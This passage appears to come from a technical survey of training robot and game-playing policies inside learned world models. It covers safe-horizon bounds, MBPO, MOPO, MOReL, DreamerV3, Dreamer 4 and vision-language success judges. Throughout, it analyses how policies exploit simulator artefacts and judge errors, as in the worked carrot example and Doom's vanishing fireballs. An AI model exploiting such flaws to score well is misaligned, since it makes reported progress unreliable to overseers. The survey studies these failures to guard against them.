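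The reverse translation does not always work. Suppose the true reward is 1 for pressing button A and the proxy reward is 1 for pressing button B, and that one policy always presses A while another always presses B. These rewards are hackable, but no simulator could misorder the two policies, because their returns don't depend on where the agent is.

The guarantee that holds for rewards when the set of policies is finite does not carry over to world models. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns 1 at every step in any possible world, another earns 0 at every step, and a third always ends up in between. Every simulator ranks these three correctly, so no imperfect simulator can rank them differently yet safely, as the guarantee would require. This failure is rather harmless, because nobody could exploit a simulator on those policies. The paper leaves open whether some reasonable condition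 would restore the guarantee. A developer who compares five saved versions of a policy in a generated world therefore has no such guarantee, though five are few enough to test on hardware.

### The safe horizon

Since exact safety is out of reach, the paper relaxes the definition. Two transition functions are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies is misordered and both gaps exceed $\varepsilon$, so that reality favours $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator favours $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ the simulator's largest transition error (the earlier $e_p$), this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

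$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof finds the horizon at which the tight value bound equals $\varepsilon$. If no policy's simulated value is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the simulated and real gaps between a misordered pair of policies cannot add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so they cannot both exceed $\varepsilon$. One gap can still exceed $\varepsilon$, so a pair would count as safe even if the worse policy scored very slightly higher in the simulator and almost $2\varepsilon$ lower in reality.

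With an error of $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, the most that one step can earn, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps at the same tolerance requires cutting $\delta$ to about 0.0001. By the paper's rule of thumb, an effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ is always safe, so a horizon ten times as long needs about a hundredth of the error.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a policy that sees the full state, and one known reward that is the same in both worlds. Video worlds violate all of these assumptions. Their states are continuous, and for sharp pixel predictions $\delta$ is close to 1, where the formula gives $1+\varepsilon$, hardly more than one step. The policy sees images rather than the full state, and the reward comes from a judge that makes its own mistakes on generated frames. The judge's mistakes are the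 easiest of these problems to handle in theory, because the proof needs only a limit on each policy's value error, and the error from the judge can be added to that limit. With the error rates of the earlier example at $\gamma = 0.9$, this raises the guaranteed tolerance from 0.83 to 1.01. The other problems have no such fix yet, and the paper leaves continuous and partly observed environments to future work.

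### An honest policy loses to an artefact

This example uses invented numbers to compare two policies for putting the carrot on the plate. The first succeeds in 60% of attempts, both on the robot and in the generated footage. A judge with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 gives it a mean reward of $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.46$.

The other policy makes a quick wrist movement that the video model handles badly. In 70% of rollouts the movement triggers a visual artefact, a blurred carrot that settles on the plate, and the judge accepts 90% of these clips. The remaining 30% look ordinary, and in those the policy succeeds one time in ten, for a mean reward of 0.16. Its total is

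$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.16 = 0.678.$$

Training favours the second policy. On a real robot the artefact doesn't occur, so every attempt is ordinary and the policy succeeds 10% of the time.

| | Honest policy | Artefact policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the real robot | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reward from the judge above | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Reward if the judge never errs on ordinary footage | 0.60 | 0.66 |
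| Reward if the judge accepts only half the artefacts | 0.46 | 0.40 |

A judge that makes no errors on ordinary footage still picks the wrong policy over the honest one unless it accepts fewer than 59% of artefacts. Testing its accuracy on ordinary clips cannot measure this rate, because those clips contain no artefacts.

The policy can switch to the wrist movement gradually. If it uses the movement in a share $x$ of its rollouts and attempts a real grasp in the rest, its reward is $0.46 + 0.218x$ and its true success rate is $0.60 - 0.50x$. Every increase in $x$ therefore raises the reward while lowering the success rate. Once exploration has produced the movement, the gradient favours it.

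Someone who watched only the judge's score would see steady progress throughout the training run. At first, learning to grasp raises both the reward and the real success rate. Once the policy finds the artefact, the reward keeps climbing from 0.46 while real success falls from 60% toward 10%. Skalse and colleagues describe curves of this shape in two earlier experiments, in which proxy and true reward first rise together and then the true reward suddenly collapses.

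If the clip shows a recognisable carrot ending on the plate, this is model exploitation. If it shows an orange smear that no careful viewer would call a carrot, the judge has also made an error, so reward hacking is involved too. The policy's reward is the same in both cases.

### Short rollouts from real states

Researchers were limiting model exploitation well before anyone defined it this way, and the three best-known methods date from 2019 and 2020. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). The agent records what happens when it acts in the real environment, and a group of neural networks learns to predict next states and rewards from those records. The method then picks recorded states at random, runs the current policy in the learned model for only $k$ steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Simulator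 error therefore builds up over only $k$ steps instead of a whole episode.

Their analysis weighs two errors. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the distance between the current policy and the one that gathered the data, and $\epsilon_m$ the model's error under the current policy, both as total variation distances. Combining two terms of their bound, the true return falls short of the return in this branched scheme by at most

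$$2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Longer rollouts shrink the first term, which comes from starting in states that an older policy reached, and enlarge the second. An extra step lowers their sum as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$, so using the model helps only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. A stricter version assumes that model error rises in full with every change in the policy. Under that assumption, an extra step always raises the sum, so the best $k$ is zero. Janner and colleagues justify using the model with measurements showing that, with more training data, its error grew more slowly as the policy moved away from the older one.

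On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Janner and colleagues also checked directly for exploitation by comparing a trained policy's returns in the model with its real returns. The two were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real returns. This is good evidence that short rollouts can work, but the agent kept collecting real data, which could correct the model wherever the policy went next.

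A generated video world used in place of the robot lacks that correction. Real starting frames are easy to find in recordings, but rewards are harder to get. MBPO learns from true rewards to predict a reward at every step, whereas a judge usually gives one verdict at the end, so a short rollout that starts early in the task stops before there is anything to judge. Short rollouts also limit slow drift better than sudden faults such as the blurred carrot, which needs only a few frames.

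*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting rollout length accordingly, instead of using the same length for every rollout.

### Penalties for uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning the agent has a fixed dataset and no further contact with the real environment, so errors in the model stay uncorrected. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

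$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

If $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error, and $\lambda$ is $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, then a policy's penalised return is never higher than its real return. A policy can therefore gain nothing by visiting places where the model is wrong. Yu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy's real return is at least that of any other policy, minus $2\lambda$ times the other policy's accumulated uncertainty.

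At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the prescribed $\lambda$ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 lowers the reward for a step by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$ by hand. For $u$ they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the group predicts for its own output, an estimate that, they write, "lacks theoretical guarantees". Even so, the penalised method had a higher average score than plain MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, although many of the scores varied widely between runs.

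For the carrot, the penalty must close a gap of 0.218 in mean reward. A penalty of about 0.31 per artefact rollout is enough if it applies to every artefact and nothing else. It is difficult to get $u$ to rise on artefacts, because several video models trained on the same mostly successful recordings may all draw the carrot on the plate with confidence. The theory also assumes the reward is known. Yu and colleagues note that it extends to a learned reward if $u$ also bounds the reward's error, which here means that someone must know where the judge is unreliable.

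*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared such penalties with the models' actual errors. The penalties detected wrong dynamics well but were less accurate at detecting generated data that lay far from the dataset. Detecting wrong dynamics matters more here, and the study also found that a model's error doesn't necessarily grow with distance from its data. The tests used low-dimensional simulated states, so they don't establish how uncertainty estimates behave on video.

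### Halting in unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict cutoff where MOPO applies a soft penalty. A detector labels each combination of state and action as known if it can guarantee that the model's error there is at most $\alpha$, and as unknown otherwise. An unknown combination sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. The agent trains in this pessimistic version of the world. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's softer penalty may have an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

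Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic world exceeds its real value by at most a term proportional to $\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus a term for errors in the starting state. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the first term alone is 198, while values can only range from −100 to 100, so the guarantee is practically empty at that horizon. The experiments were more encouraging. With halting, progress was stable, and the value in the pessimistic world never substantially exceeded the real one. Without safeguards, training in the learned model often went well for a few hundred updates and then deteriorated, as we would expect if the policy were exploiting the model's errors.

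The working detector is also a stand-in, which treats a state as unknown when the predictions of four trained models differ by more than a tuned threshold. If a halt in the carrot example ends the rollout with reward 0, the detector needs to catch only 35% of the artefacts for the honest policy to earn the higher average reward, or 49% if it also halts a fifth of the honest rollouts by mistake. A catch rate measured beforehand will tend to fall as training continues against the detector, because the artefacts that still earn a reward are the ones it misses.

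Like MOPO, MOReL assumes the reward is known. Neither method alone guards against a judge that accepts a wrong outcome in a state the video model predicts accurately.

### What later work found

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, still presents uncertainty penalties and pessimistic worlds as the usual protection in offline training with a learned model. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts early in regions it flags as unreliable, and shows that this amounts to planning in a MOReL-style world where the episode ends without a large penalty. WoVR and HaWMPO adapt similar restraints to generated video.

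Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, question why the classical penalty-based methods worked. They replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones and changed nothing else. The methods then failed on most of the test environments, although performance should have improved if simulator error were the main obstacle. With perfect dynamics there is no uncertainty, so every penalty drops to zero and all the methods become identical.

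Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. When a rollout stops after $k$ steps, training estimates the rest of the return with a learned value function. Some states can appear only at the last step, so training uses their values as targets but never corrects them. The policy then steers toward whichever of these states happen to have inflated values. Model exploitation cannot explain the result, because the estimated values grew so large that they would have required rewards of about 100 million per step, while the rewards the agent collected in the model stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. If this explanation is right, the penalties had mostly been suppressing the inflated values by accident. Sims and colleagues propose making the value estimates themselves pessimistic, which still works when the dynamics are perfect.

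This weakens the benchmark results as evidence that MOPO and MOReL limit simulator error, although their theorems still hold. In generated worlds, a better video model could also cause training on truncated rollouts to fail if the only protection is an uncertainty penalty. Running each rollout to the end and using only the final verdict avoids this failure, but simulator error can build up over the longer rollouts.

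## Reward and continuation predictors inside latent world models

A video game's code computes the true reward, so a researcher can train an agent on a learned reward and then test it in the real game to see how well the learned reward worked. Most experiments of this kind use latent world models, which predict the next compressed state instead of the next image. In one of the earliest, the model learned to predict when the episode would end but not the reward, and the agent still exploited the model.

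### The learned version of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) uses a Doom scenario called Take Cover, in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the player can step left, step right or stay put. The game has no explicit reward, so Ha and Schmidhuber gave a reward of 1 for each time step the player survived. A rollout lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved when the player survives more than 750 steps on average.

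*World Models* first recorded 10,000 rollouts of a random policy in the real game. It then used these recordings to train a network that compresses each frame into 64 numbers, $z_t$, and a recurrent network that keeps its memory in a hidden state, $h_t$. Given the player's action, the recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over $z_{t+1}$ and the probability that the player dies in the next frame. The policy is a single linear layer with 1,088 parameters that reads $z_t$ and $h_t$. An evolutionary search tuned it for survival inside the learned game, and the finished policies were then tested in the real game.

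The agent earns 1 for every step it survives, so its reward depends entirely on the death prediction. The learned episode ends when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this cutoff more stable than drawing the outcome at random from the predicted probability, since death is unlikely at any single step. But with the cutoff, a predicted 40% risk of death never ends the episode. If the 40% is accurate, a player who takes such a risk three times survives about 22% of the time in the real game and always in the learned one.

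In the first runs, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved so as to extinguish it, which real Doom doesn't allow. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the model being wrong in situations far from the random recordings, and to the policy reading the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. In the terms used so far, this is a simulator error, because a prediction of survival is correct when there is no fireball in the learned game.

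Ha and Schmidhuber remedied this by making the learned game more random. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw of $z_{t+1}$ is. The predicted distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, which lets it represent separate outcomes, such as a monster firing or not firing. At a very low temperature, the model never draws the outcome in which a fireball appears. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran each policy 100 times in the real game.

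| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The policy with a nearly perfect score in its learned game did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, the real score was higher than the imagined one because the noise makes the learned game harder than the real game. Fireballs move erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. From 0.10 to 1.15, the real score rises as the imagined score falls, so choosing the temperature by imagined score would have selected the worst policy in the table. Ha and Schmidhuber could pick 1.15 only because they could also test each policy in the real game,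 and a world generated from a text prompt has no real game to test in.

### DreamerV3 from image to return

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of an agent that learns a reward predictor and a continuation predictor together with its world model. As the agent plays in the real environment, it records what happens, trains the world model on the recordings, and trains its policy inside the world model. Every reward and end-of-episode flag that the world model learns from therefore comes from the real environment.

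For each recorded step, an encoder turns the image $x_t$ into a set of discrete codes, $z_t$. A recurrent network updates its memory from the previous step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state, from which a decoder reconstructs the image, a reward head predicts the reward $\hat{r}_t$, and a continuation head predicts $\hat{c}_t$, the probability that the episode continues. Each head is a one-layer network. Another network, the dynamics predictor, estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone.

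All three outputs share one loss, in which each counts equally:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t,h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t,h_t).$$

The last term is ordinary logistic regression. If the head predicts a 0.5 chance of continuing at a step where the agent dies, the loss for that step is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Because deaths are rare, the average loss is a poor guide to how well the head predicts them. If one step in 1,000 ends an episode, a head that ignores its input and always outputs 0.999 misses every death but has an average loss of only 0.008 per step.

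Rewards range from hundredths of a point in some games to hundreds of thousands in others. To handle this range, the reward head outputs probabilities over a row of bins, spaced exponentially from about −485 million to +485 million. Its prediction is the average of the bin positions, weighted by those probabilities. A true reward between two bins becomes a pair of weights. If the neighbouring bins were at 0 and 2, a reward of 0.5 would put 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Training compares only probabilities, so a large reward doesn't produce a large gradient. Hafner and colleagues also set the head's output weights to zero at the start, because randomly initialised heads predicted large rewards that didn't exist, which delayed learning.

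The policy trains on imagined rollouts that start from a recorded state and run for 15 steps. At each step the policy picks an action, the recurrent network updates $h$, the dynamics predictor supplies $\hat{z}$, and the two heads predict reward and continuation. The rollout contains no images. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this background planning, because the planning is used to train the policy rather than to search for an action when the agent acts.

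The reward and continuation heads train on codes that the encoder computes from real images, but in imagination they receive codes generated by the dynamics predictor. A separate loss pulls the two sets of codes together. Hafner and colleagues switch it off once the difference falls below 1 nat (a unit of information), to keep the model from making its codes trivially easy to predict. As a result, the reward head receives states that are close to its training data but don't match it. This mismatch is tolerable in DreamerV3 because the policy keeps playing the real game, and the states it reaches there are added to the training data with their true rewards.

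The return for an imagined rollout works backwards from its last step $T$:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big), \qquad R_T = v_T .$$

Here $v_t$ is the estimate of a third network, the critic, which learns to predict future reward. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is 0.95, so the return relies mostly on the imagined rewards and partly on the critic. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. With a steady reward of 1 per step, the full return is 333, and the 15 imagined steps contribute only 14.7 of it. The other 96% comes from the critic, which learns mainly from the same predicted rewards and continuations. Hafner and colleagues anchor the critic with a second loss, weighted 0.3, that uses the recorded rewards.

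### Errors in the continuation signal

In the return, $c_t$ multiplies $\gamma$, so a wrong continuation value acts like a wrong discount factor. When the product is near 1, small errors in it change the value a lot. For example, if the reward is 1 at every step and the head outputs the same $\hat{c}$ each time, the value is $1/(1-\gamma\hat{c})$.

| Predicted chance of going on | Value at $\gamma = 0.997$ |
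|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 77 |
| 0.999 | 250 |
| 1 | 333 |

When a state should end the episode, such as one where the carrot has reached the plate, the correct value is the 1 at the top. A predicted continuation probability of 0.5 doubles that value, and 0.9 multiplies it by almost ten. When the episode should continue, the correct value is the 333 at the bottom, and wrongly predicting a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending lowers it by a quarter.

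Errors in the continuation head's predictions at death can change which action is best. Suppose that being alive is worth 200 in future rewards, and that the agent can either play safe or grab an item worth 40 at a 30% risk of dying. Playing safe is worth $0.997 \times 200 = 199$. Grabbing the item is worth $40 + 0.997 \times 0.7 \times 200 = 180$, since no further reward follows death, so the agent should play safe. If the continuation head instead gives the death state a 0.5 chance of continuing, and the model imagines an ordinary living state afterwards, death is worth $0.997 \times 0.5 \times 200 = 100$. The value of the risky action then rises to 209, and the policy learns to take the risk. With a head that always outputs 0.999, dying barely lowers the predicted return.

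The harm depends on what the model imagines after the episode ends. If it imagines a frozen game-over screen without rewards, a continuation of 0.5 does no harm because it multiplies zero. But recorded episodes end at death, so the training data doesn't determine what the model will imagine afterward.

The environment can also end episodes at the wrong moment. In Minecraft, the standard research environment ended an episode as soon as the player broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes drops to the ground and the player has to pick it up, so many successful episodes ended before the reward arrived. A continuation head trained on those recordings would have correctly learned that breaking diamond ore ends the episode. Hafner and colleagues removed the rule, and episodes in their version end at death or after 36,000 steps.

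### DreamerV3's scores and ablations

DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Minecraft. There, the environment gives a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from a log to a diamond, the first time the player reaches it in an episode. It also subtracts 0.01 for each heart lost and adds 0.01 for each heart restored. Only the first log earns a reward, and the current image doesn't show whether the player has already had one. The agent therefore also receives its inventory counts and the highest count of each item so far. The reward head can predict reward much more easily with these inputs than from video alone, because they include nearly the same variables that the reward code uses.

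All ten training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the other methods did. But an earlier version of the work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reports that only 0.4% of episodes yielded a diamond at the end of training. The average return was 9.1, against 7.1 for the best of three competing methods.

Two of the ablations, experiments that remove one part to see what it contributed, are relevant to the heads. One replaced the binned predictions for reward and critic together. This lowered average performance over 14 tasks, but by less than removing the losses that keep the codes predictable. The other blocked either the reward and value errors or the image errors from shaping the latent state. The agent relied mostly on the image errors, so the latent state is largely shaped by image reconstruction, and the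 reward head makes its predictions from that state. Neither experiment isolates the continuation head. All the ablations also compare whole agents by final score, which doesn't measure how often a head was wrong on an imagined state.

### MuZero, TD-MPC2 and DIAMOND

Other designs do not reconstruct observations. MuZero (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020) trains its latent state only to predict the reward, the value and the next move, which are what it needs for planning. The rewards it learns from come from the game. Before acting, MuZero searches through imagined moves. It has no continuation head. Instead, its training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so a search should gain nothing by running past the end.

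TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) takes a similar approach for simulated robots. It learns a deterministic latent transition, a reward, a value and a policy, and plans a few steps ahead before each action. The original version also has no continuation head, which it didn't need because its benchmark episodes run for a fixed number of steps. *MuDreamer* (2024) removes image reconstruction from DreamerV3.

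The scores don't show whether reconstructing images improves a reward predictor, because the agents also differ in planning, networks and amount of computation. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 beats MuZero overall on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation, but MuZero wins some games. In the paper's 2023 version, MuZero scores 56,835 on Alien to DreamerV3's 10,977, but only 100 on Private Eye to DreamerV3's 26,432. DreamerV3 performs about as well as TD-MPC2 when both receive joint positions and better when both receive images.

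DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) predicts full images rather than latent states. Its diffusion model generates the next Atari frame by refining noise step by step. A separate network with its own memory, trained on labelled play from the real game, uses the frames and actions to predict the sign of the reward and whether the episode has ended. After about two hours of real play in each of 26 games, the agent averaged 1.46 times the human score.

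Unlike a head on the generator's internal representation, DIAMOND's reward network can inherit only errors that are visible in the frames. Those errors still matter a lot in Atari. Alonso and colleagues show frames from an earlier world model, IRIS, in which an enemy in the game Asterix turns into a reward item and back again. Even an accurate reward network would reward the agent for touching the enemy while it looks like a reward item. They argue that getting such details right, though each covers only a few pixels, explains part of DIAMOND's advantage. But the score again measures the whole agent, so it doesn't isolate the effect of these details.

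### Dreamer 4 and offline Minecraft

DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct images, which suggests learning the world from plentiful video first and adding the reward afterwards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) take this approach with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They trained a two-billion-parameter video model on 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors. The agent never interacted with the game during training, so no new gameplay could correct errors in the model or the reward head once the policy began to explore.

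The reward labels came from event annotations that accompany the recordings, such as an item entering the inventory. Hafner and colleagues turned these into 20 tasks, each with a reward of 1 when the player achieves it and 0 otherwise. They added tokens to the transformer that specify the current task, and trained a small reward head and a small policy head on the output at those tokens. Both heads predict the current step and several steps ahead. The task tokens can attend to all the other tokens, but the other tokens cannot attend to them, so the imagined video depends on the actions and not on the task. The concern about Genie 4's captions therefore does not apply here.

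Half of the training sequences were ordinary play, and half were sequences in which the player achieved one of the tasks. The video model's loss used only the ordinary half, "to avoid optimistic generations". The paper describes no such restriction for the reward head. Its training data therefore contains success far more often than ordinary play does, which probably pushes its predictions up on ambiguous frames.

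Then came training in imagination, with rollouts that start from recorded moments. Three choices limit how far the policy can run after errors:

- The transformer stays frozen, so the video and the reward head don't drift while the policy learns.
- The update uses only the sign of each result, better or worse than the critic expected. A wildly inflated reward therefore counts no more than a slightly inflated one, though it still counts.
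- A penalty holds the policy near a copy of itself from before this stage, which imitated the contractors.

Dreamer 4's return contains the same continuation factor as DreamerV3's. But the loss that trains the added heads covers only actions and rewards, and Dreamer 4 doesn't examine the continuation signal in its comparisons.

In real Minecraft, Dreamer 4 reached a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and a diamond in 0.7%. Imitation with Gemma 3, a vision-language model, reached the iron pickaxe in 11%. The most informative baseline is Dreamer 4's own policy before imagination training. Practice in the learned world made that policy more successful and faster at all four milestones that Hafner and colleagues compared, and it helped most at the hard ones. This is good evidence that a learned reward and a learned world can together be accurate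 enough to improve a policy without correction from the real game. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, since no run used the true reward inside the learned world or a deliberately damaged reward head.

The diamond rate isn't comparable to DreamerV3's lower rate of 0.4%, because DreamerV3 played for 30 minutes with simplified crafting and faster digging, and it learned by playing the game.

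Separate tests of the video model indicate where the reward could go wrong. A person tried to carry out 16 tasks inside each of several learned Minecraft worlds, and completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier model. Building failed in Oasis because, after the player placed a few blocks, the model filled in large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion". In a task such as building a wall, it would be a false success, because the model rather than the agent would have produced the wall. Dreamer 4 avoids this, but items in its inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, which could lead to wrong rewards because the milestones it rewards are items.

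### Heads without environment rewards

All these predictors, including Liu and colleagues' reward head for robot video, learn to reproduce a reward that already existed. Atari has a score, the robot simulators compute a reward from positions, and the Minecraft recordings came with a log of events. A scene generated from the prompt "a flooded market street at dusk" has no existing reward to learn from. Someone could apply a head trained on one game to a generated scene that resembles it, but none of these experiments uses a reward head outside the environment that supplied its labels.

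Dreamer 4 includes a related transfer test, on action labels. Hafner and colleagues withheld all action labels for two of Minecraft's three dimensions, the Nether and the End, but kept the video. The model still recovered about 76 to 80% of the benefit of full action labels, depending on the image measure. In another test, labelling the actions in 100 of 2,541 hours recovered at least 85% of that benefit. They ran no such experiment with reward labels, so it remains unknown how many hours of scored play a reward head needs, or whether it would detect success in a place where its training data contained none.

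A navigation system from 2026 replaces the environment's reward with something that a robot's own records contain. Wang, Gao and Shen (2026), in *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models*, train a model that takes a camera image, a candidate sequence of movements and a picture of the goal, and outputs a score for how well the movements lead to the goal. It doesn't generate a picture. For each recorded image they know which movements the robot actually made and what it saw on arrival, so they use one of those later images as the goal. They then borrow movement sequences from other recordings as alternatives. The label for an alternative is

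$$C = -\log(d + \epsilon),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the place the alternative leads to and the place where the goal picture was taken, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With natural logarithms, distances in metres and $\epsilon$ ignored, the label is 2.3 at ten centimetres, 0 at one metre and −2.3 at ten metres. The last metre therefore matters as much as the nine before it. The policy first imitates the sequences that score best, and then generates its own and receives the score as its reward.

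The labels come from measured straight-line distance, so no one had to define a reward or mark a success. Wang and colleagues report better navigation than earlier methods on three datasets and on real robots. But two points half a metre apart can be on opposite sides of a wall. A borrowed sequence that would drive the robot through the wall still gets a high label, because no one ever drove it and so no recording contains the collision.

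The method also requires that success depend only on the robot's position. This is true in navigation, so a record of the robot's movements is enough to compute the label. But success at putting a carrot on a plate depends on the distance between the carrot and the plate, which a record of the arm's movements doesn't contain.

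## How accurately models judge task success in real footage

A camera over the table records the carrot and the plate only as pixels. To get a reward, a developer needs a model that compares those pixels with the instruction "put the carrot on the plate". Most such judges were made for physical robots and ordinary simulators, where the footage shows what actually happened, so tests on that footage measure the judge's errors with no simulator error mixed in.

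### From a sentence to a number

One early method, from around 2023, compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input, and training on captioned images brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together. With $\phi_I$ for the image network and $\phi_T$ for the text network, the reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\phi_I(o_H)\cdot\phi_T(g)}{\lVert\phi_I(o_H)\rVert\,\lVert\phi_T(g)\rVert}.$$

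*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies LIV, which scores how closely an image matches a sentence, to the final frame of a rollout. RoboCLIP instead compares a video of the rollout with a demonstration video by multiplying their embeddings. Both scores measure resemblance, which is a weak stand-in for success. An image of a carrot on a plate and an image of a carrot beside the plate have the same objects, colours and background, so their scores will probably be close.

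A more direct method is to ask a VLM whether the robot succeeded and give a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Du and colleagues did this in 2023 with SuccessVQA, fine-tuning the VLM Flamingo. Many developers now skip the fine-tuning. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) uses an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as its baseline. The model receives the instruction and a sample of the episode's frames, and it answers once, at the end of the episode.

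A rubric leaves room for partial credit. RoboReward, a 2026 model that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL on robot videos, outputs a score from 1 to 5. Luo and colleagues use the expected score, mapped to the range from 0 to 1. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to score $k$, a linear mapping gives

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{4}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k - 1\Big).$$

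If a model is split evenly between 3 and 5, the reward is therefore 0.75. Robometer, another trained robot reward model from 2026, estimates progress and the probability of success from eight frames.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) gets a progress estimate from a vision-language model (VLM) without training it on robots. In Gumbsch and colleagues' version, the VLM receives a demonstration video and the new video, and outputs a completion percentage for every frame. The reward is the last frame's percentage divided by 100. GVL shuffles the frames first, because a VLM that gets them in order could output steadily rising percentages without using their content. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GVL's own experiments, weighting real-robot training data by these estimates helped on four of seven tasks and hurt on two, with only ten trials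 per task. The GVL paper attributes the two worse results to a top-down camera that couldn't resolve progress.

A VLM can also pick the better of two clips. Developers then fit a reward model $R$ to many such choices, usually by assuming that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Once fitted, $R$ scores a single clip without a partner. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) uses comparisons without fitting a reward model. A robot policy proposes several action sequences $a_i$, a video model generates the final frame $v_i$ for each, and a VLM critic $c$ compares the frames in pairs. The robot executes the sequence with the lowest total:

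$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a_i} \sum_{j \ne i} c(v_i, v_j).$$

The 28 pairwise comparisons among eight candidate attempts rank them but don't establish that any succeeded. One attempt always comes out best, even if the gripper misses the carrot in all eight.

The likelihood rewards that Mei and colleagues list involve no question at all. A developer trains a video prediction model on recordings of experts performing the task and rewards each new frame by how probable that model finds it:

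$$\hat{r}_t = \log p_{\text{expert}}(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}).$$

Unless the likelihood model also takes text, the choice of recordings defines the goal. A robot that reaches the plate by an unusual route can score low, and one that stands still can score high, because a still scene is easy to predict. In a generated world, the likelihood model could also share the generator's faults if both learned mostly from recordings of successes.

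### Conditions that the instruction leaves out

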